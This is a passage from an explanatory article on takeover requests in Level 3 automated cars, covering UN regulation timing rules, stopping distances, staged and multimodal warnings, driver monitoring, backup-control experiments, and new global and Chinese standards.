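Level 3 works best when the takeover is predictable. The car can alert the driver minutes before a motorway ends, for example, which leaves time to put a laptop away and look at the traffic. On the Swedish test track, every driver who got a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds ahead avoided the obstacle.

Drivers also leave most of any extra warning time unused. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that takeover time rises by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds with each extra second of warning.

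The main objection is that a car can warn only about what it has detected, and some hazards appear too late for a long warning.

### How far ahead the car has to see

In ten seconds, a car travels 361 metres at 130 km/h, the highest speed the United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping allows, and 264 metres at 95 km/h. To give ten seconds' warning, the car has to detect the problem from that far away. No sensor can do this if a lorry is blocking the view or if the problem is a load that has not yet fallen off a vehicle.

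The car needs even more room if the driver ignores the request. Under the regulation, it normally waits at least ten seconds before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre, and then aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, it needs *v*² ÷ (2 × 4) metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second.

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Distance to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
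| 50 km/h | 139 m | 24 m | 163 m |
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

These totals are for a car that keeps its speed for the first ten seconds, although the regulation allows it to slow down. For a motorway exit, the car can use a map to work out where to make the request. For an unplanned event, the regulation requires the car to make the request as soon as it detects the problem, however close the problem is.

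Suppose a load falls onto the road 150 metres, or about four seconds, ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h. If the car brakes at once, it can stop in time by decelerating at 4.3 metres per second squared. If it waits 2.7 seconds for an average driver to respond, only about 52 metres remain, and the driver would have to brake at 12 metres per second squared, which is more than the tyres can manage. The automation therefore has to deal with the load itself, even while asking the driver to take over.

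The regulation requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which the system operates. If avoiding a collision would take braking of 5 metres per second squared or more, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary.

There is also a specific test for vehicles that cut in. If the other vehicle is slower by *c* metres per second, the automated car must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision is longer than:

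*c* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 metres per second squared is just enough to avoid a crash, and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before the brakes act. For a vehicle 40 km/h slower, the limit is about 1.3 seconds, less than half the average takeover time. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Bainbridge likewise wanted automation to handle any failure that leaves a person only a few seconds to respond.

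A Level 3 car that meets these requirements handles most sudden hazards itself, so the driver takes over mainly to continue a trip that would otherwise end in a stop. The driver matters more after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, when the system may no longer meet all of the regulation's requirements. A longer time budget also doesn't help with a hazard that the sensors miss, because the car never issues a takeover request.

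### Warnings in stages

Designers can split a warning into two stages, with a first signal to get ready and a second to take over. The car can then alert the driver to a possible problem, such as roadworks that may block its lane, before it is clear whether the driver will need to take over.

Drivers may learn to ignore the first signal if it is often a false alarm. They can also stop paying attention if the gap after it is too long. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, describe an experiment in which drivers preferred a seven-second gap. When the gap was nine seconds, they paid more attention to their non-driving task.

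Drivers also have to notice the first signal. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) released a peppermint scent three seconds before an audible request. Drivers reported smelling it in only two of the eight trials for which they gave an answer. Technical problems also left only 33 usable trials in the whole experiment, so it cannot show whether an early scent helps.

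The United Nations regulation requires a different kind of staging, in which the takeover request gets stronger. The car must start with a visual signal together with a sound or vibration. Within four seconds, it must strengthen the warning and include a signal the driver can feel.

Some evidence supports combining signals. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) compared a picture, a vibrating seat and both together in a simulator experiment with 40 people. Drivers reacted fastest to the combination. When the combined signal was a plain alert, they reacted fastest of all but also made the most abrupt manoeuvres. They drove most smoothly when the signal indicated which side another car was approaching from.

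The plain alert led to faster reactions but rougher driving, so a designer who tested only reaction time would choose it. However, Chu and colleagues gave each person 18 takeovers in one session and used no sound, so a driver facing a first urgent request might respond differently.

### Fitting the time budget to the driver

Because takeover times vary so much, the same warning can be too short for one driver and needlessly long for another. Liang and colleagues propose adapting it:

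time budget = predicted takeover time + preferred takeover buffer

With a buffer of 5.5 seconds, a driver expected to respond in two seconds would get 7.5 seconds of warning, and one expected to take six would get 11.5. At 100 km/h, the car would have to ask the quick driver to take over 208 metres before the problem, and the slow one 319 metres before.

The buffer figure comes from a simulator experiment in which 57 people each took over nine times at 100 km/h and steered around a collision ahead. Liang and colleagues found that safety and comfort were best with buffers of about five to six seconds. But every request came seven seconds before the car would have reached the collision, so only drivers who responded within one or two seconds had a buffer that long. Quick drivers may also steer and brake better, so the result does not show that slower drivers would do as well if they had more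 time.

The experiment better supports allowing more time in traffic. With the same seven seconds, drivers in denser traffic braked harder, steered more sharply and felt more at risk. Liang and colleagues then checked whether their adaptive budgets matched the time drivers said they would have liked. They did not have anyone drive with these budgets, so the effect on crashes is unknown.

Liang's thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026), limits adaptive budgets to foreseeable takeovers, such as those at the end of a motorway section or before bad weather, and leaves sudden obstacles to automatic manoeuvres. This is sensible, but it reduces the benefit of adapting the budget. If an exit is two kilometres away, the car can give every driver plenty of time without predicting who is slow. Adaptation would then mainly prevent requests from coming so early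 that drivers ignore them.

### Checking that the driver can respond

A longer warning does not help if the driver has fainted or climbed into the back seat. The United Nations regulation therefore requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available, and to issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt.

To detect a sleeping driver, the system looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements and use of the controls. It must give a warning unless at least two kinds of sign have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the driver does not react to the warning within 15 seconds, the system must issue a takeover request.

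If a driver fell asleep just after giving both signs, a system that used all the time allowed would take 30 seconds to detect it and spend 15 seconds warning the driver. It would then wait at least ten seconds after the takeover request before starting to stop the car. In those 55 seconds or more, a car at 130 km/h would travel at least two kilometres or so. A better system could act sooner, but even this one would usually stop the car before anything on the road required the driver.

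Monitoring can also prevent takeovers that are fast but careless. If a driver grips the wheel after a request, the system may treat this as a takeover only if it also confirms that the driver is paying attention, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Drivers can still override the system by steering firmly enough. However, a camera cannot detect whether someone looking at the road has understood what they see, as with the Swedish drivers who hit an object they were looking at.

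Once the driver has switched the system off, it must not change automatically into a Level 2 mode that keeps steering or controlling speed. This rule should help prevent confusion about who is driving. The system may still fade out its steering help, and emergency braking stays on.

### When the driver does not respond

The ten seconds in the regulation are the shortest time the car must normally wait before it starts to stop, though they are sometimes taken as the time a driver needs. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, from a British government project, cites response times of 3 to 20 seconds after a request. Some drivers will therefore take longer than ten seconds, but they can still take over while the car is slowing down.

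During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so they can use a hard shoulder if there is one. After stopping, the car must stay still until the driver moves it, and the driver must restart the engine before using the automation again.

Automatic stopping is not always safe, because the car may stop in its lane if the next lane is full or a fault prevents a lane change. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes about nine seconds, which gives the drivers behind some time to react, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is still dangerous. A driver who responds late may still prevent the car from stopping there.

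The evidence on takeover time suggests that ten seconds is enough for nearly all alert drivers to make a first input. Full recovery can take longer, about 15 seconds in some experiments. The regulation fits this evidence reasonably well, provided that the automation can keep the car safe in the meantime.

### Keeping the person in control

Designers could instead let people drive and use automation to catch their mistakes. The driver then keeps practising and usually knows what the traffic is doing. The Swedish drivers who steered for themselves all avoided the obstacle.

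ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* describes the problem this approach avoids. The road-safety group objects to hands-free Level 2 systems because drivers pay less attention as the systems improve, but remain legally responsible for everything the car does.

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested the alternative of using automation as the driver's backup, in a desktop simulator at Delft. They recruited 91 students and analysed the results of 89. All had to remember and report numbers shown on a laptop beside the screen during a drive of less than three minutes. Some supervised automation, some drove without any, and the rest drove themselves with a backup system that took over when an eye tracker detected that they were distracted.

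One version of the backup took over and slowed the car whenever the driver looked away for too long. The other did so only if the driver looked away for too long and the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. During each drive, a fallen tree appeared in the road about five seconds away at 70 km/h, and then a stalled motorcycle appeared about two seconds away at the same speed.

| How people drove | Encounters with an obstacle | No response | Collisions |
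|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising, hands off the wheel | 26 | 12 | – |
| Supervising, one hand on the wheel | 26 | 4 | – |
| Backup for distraction alone | 52 | 0 | 12 |
| Backup for distraction plus danger | 50 | 3 | 33 |
| No automation | 24 | – | 0 |

Cabrall and colleagues emphasise that drivers failed to respond in 31 per cent of the encounters under supervised automation but only 3 per cent with the backup. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers used records of steering and braking for the supervised groups and an experimenter's judgement for the backup groups. In another five of the backup collisions, they did not know whether the driver had noticed the obstacle.

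More worryingly, drivers with a backup hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters, while those with no automation never did. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of these collisions to faults in how the system switched between driver and automation. In another 19, the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back.

Those 19 collisions may be partly due to a programming error. The researchers meant the system to count drivers as attentive after they had looked at the road for two seconds, but it required four. A driver who looked up just as the tree appeared would have had only about a second left to act. The error is easy to fix. The harder problem is that a backup also has to hand control back, possibly in the middle of an emergency.

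It is also unclear which version was safer. The version that reacted to distraction alone had fewer collisions, but it controlled the car 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the other, and slowed the car so much that people disliked this version. Its drivers covered an average of 1.9 kilometres. A car travelling at a steady 70 km/h would have met the motorcycle after about 2.3 kilometres, so many of these drivers may never have reached it.

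Drivers with a backup looked away about as much as those with no automation (54 and 53 per cent of the time), while supervising drivers looked away 75 per cent of the time. This supports the idea that people pay more attention when they are driving. But even those who were driving looked away for more than half of a very short drive, so keeping a person in control does not ensure that they watch the road. It also takes away the time to do something else that many buyers want from automation.

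### Requiring no takeover

A Level 4 car doesn't need its passenger to catch up with the situation in a few seconds, so it makes no difference whether the passenger has kept up their driving skills, is busy with a phone call or is asleep.

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, chose this approach after lending a motorway prototype to employees. The employees had agreed to watch the road, but the company found that some soon stopped. The trial was not a controlled experiment. It also tested people who were supposed to supervise the car, so it is stronger evidence against Level 2 cars than against Level 3 cars that request a takeover.

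The main objection to Level 4 is that the automation has to handle everything that happens within its limits, including its own faults. It cannot rely on a passenger to deal with a blocked road or a failed sensor. Engineers can make the task easier by restricting where and when the car drives, but then it is useful for fewer trips. A car that stops in every uncertain situation may also block traffic or leave its passengers somewhere dangerous.

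People may still help from a distance, for example by advising a stopped car how to get around roadworks. Like a driver taking over, a remote helper has to work out what is going on, but has more time to do so if the car is stopped somewhere safe. A helper who had to steer around a hazard at speed would be under the same time pressure as that driver.

Regulators are preparing for cars without a driver. In June 2026, the United Nations vehicle forum adopted its rules for automated driving and amended about ninety existing regulations, partly to allow for vehicles with no traditional controls, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

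### The global and Chinese rules

The new rules are called Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They cover a much wider range of automation than the lane-keeping regulation.

The rules rely heavily on what manufacturers can demonstrate. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal that went to the vote. A manufacturer has to run a safety management system and test the automation in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also document a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that the system can do the whole driving task safely. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer has to keep monitoring and reporting on their safety.

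This approach can suit many kinds of vehicle, but for a Level 3 car much depends on the takeover evidence the manufacturer uses. Average times from volunteers who had just practised would make late responses look rarer than they are. Monitoring cars in use could reveal the slow responses that short experiments miss. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

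China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that the standard replaces a recommended one from 2024 and also covers remote assistance. A Level 3 car must be able to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

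The evidence supports this requirement, because sleeping drivers are among those most likely to miss a request. But "ready" could mean only that the driver is awake and in the seat, or it could also mean that their hands are empty. A car that checks only whether the driver's eyes are open would not account for the delay that handheld devices cause.

China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026), published before the Chinese standard was released, reported that the standard also strengthens user training and the information drivers receive. However, explanation without practice seems to do little to improve takeovers.

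### Level 3 cars on the road

Carmakers have been slow to adopt Level 3. Mercedes was the first to meet the United Nations regulation, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, and gave drivers ten seconds to take over. But Mercedes and BMW have since stepped back from Level 3, BMW because of weak demand. General Motors and Volkswagen have yet to put their systems on sale.

China approved its first two Level 3 models for public roads in December 2025, both electric saloons. China Daily reports that the Changan model may drive itself in a single lane in congestion, at up to 50 km/h, on certain expressways in Chongqing. The Arcfox model may do so at up to 80 km/h on certain motorways in Beijing.

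Low speeds make a takeover much easier, but they also make the system less useful to the buyer. The original United Nations rules allowed a maximum of 60 km/h, and *ALKS*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes such a system as mainly a traffic-jam assistant. A driver who rarely sits in motorway jams has little reason to pay for one, which may help to explain the weak demand.

Legal responsibility may also discourage carmakers from selling Level 3 systems. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reports that a Chinese draft law would make the carmaker liable while Level 3 is active. A carmaker that sells a capable Level 2 system instead can leave the driver responsible.
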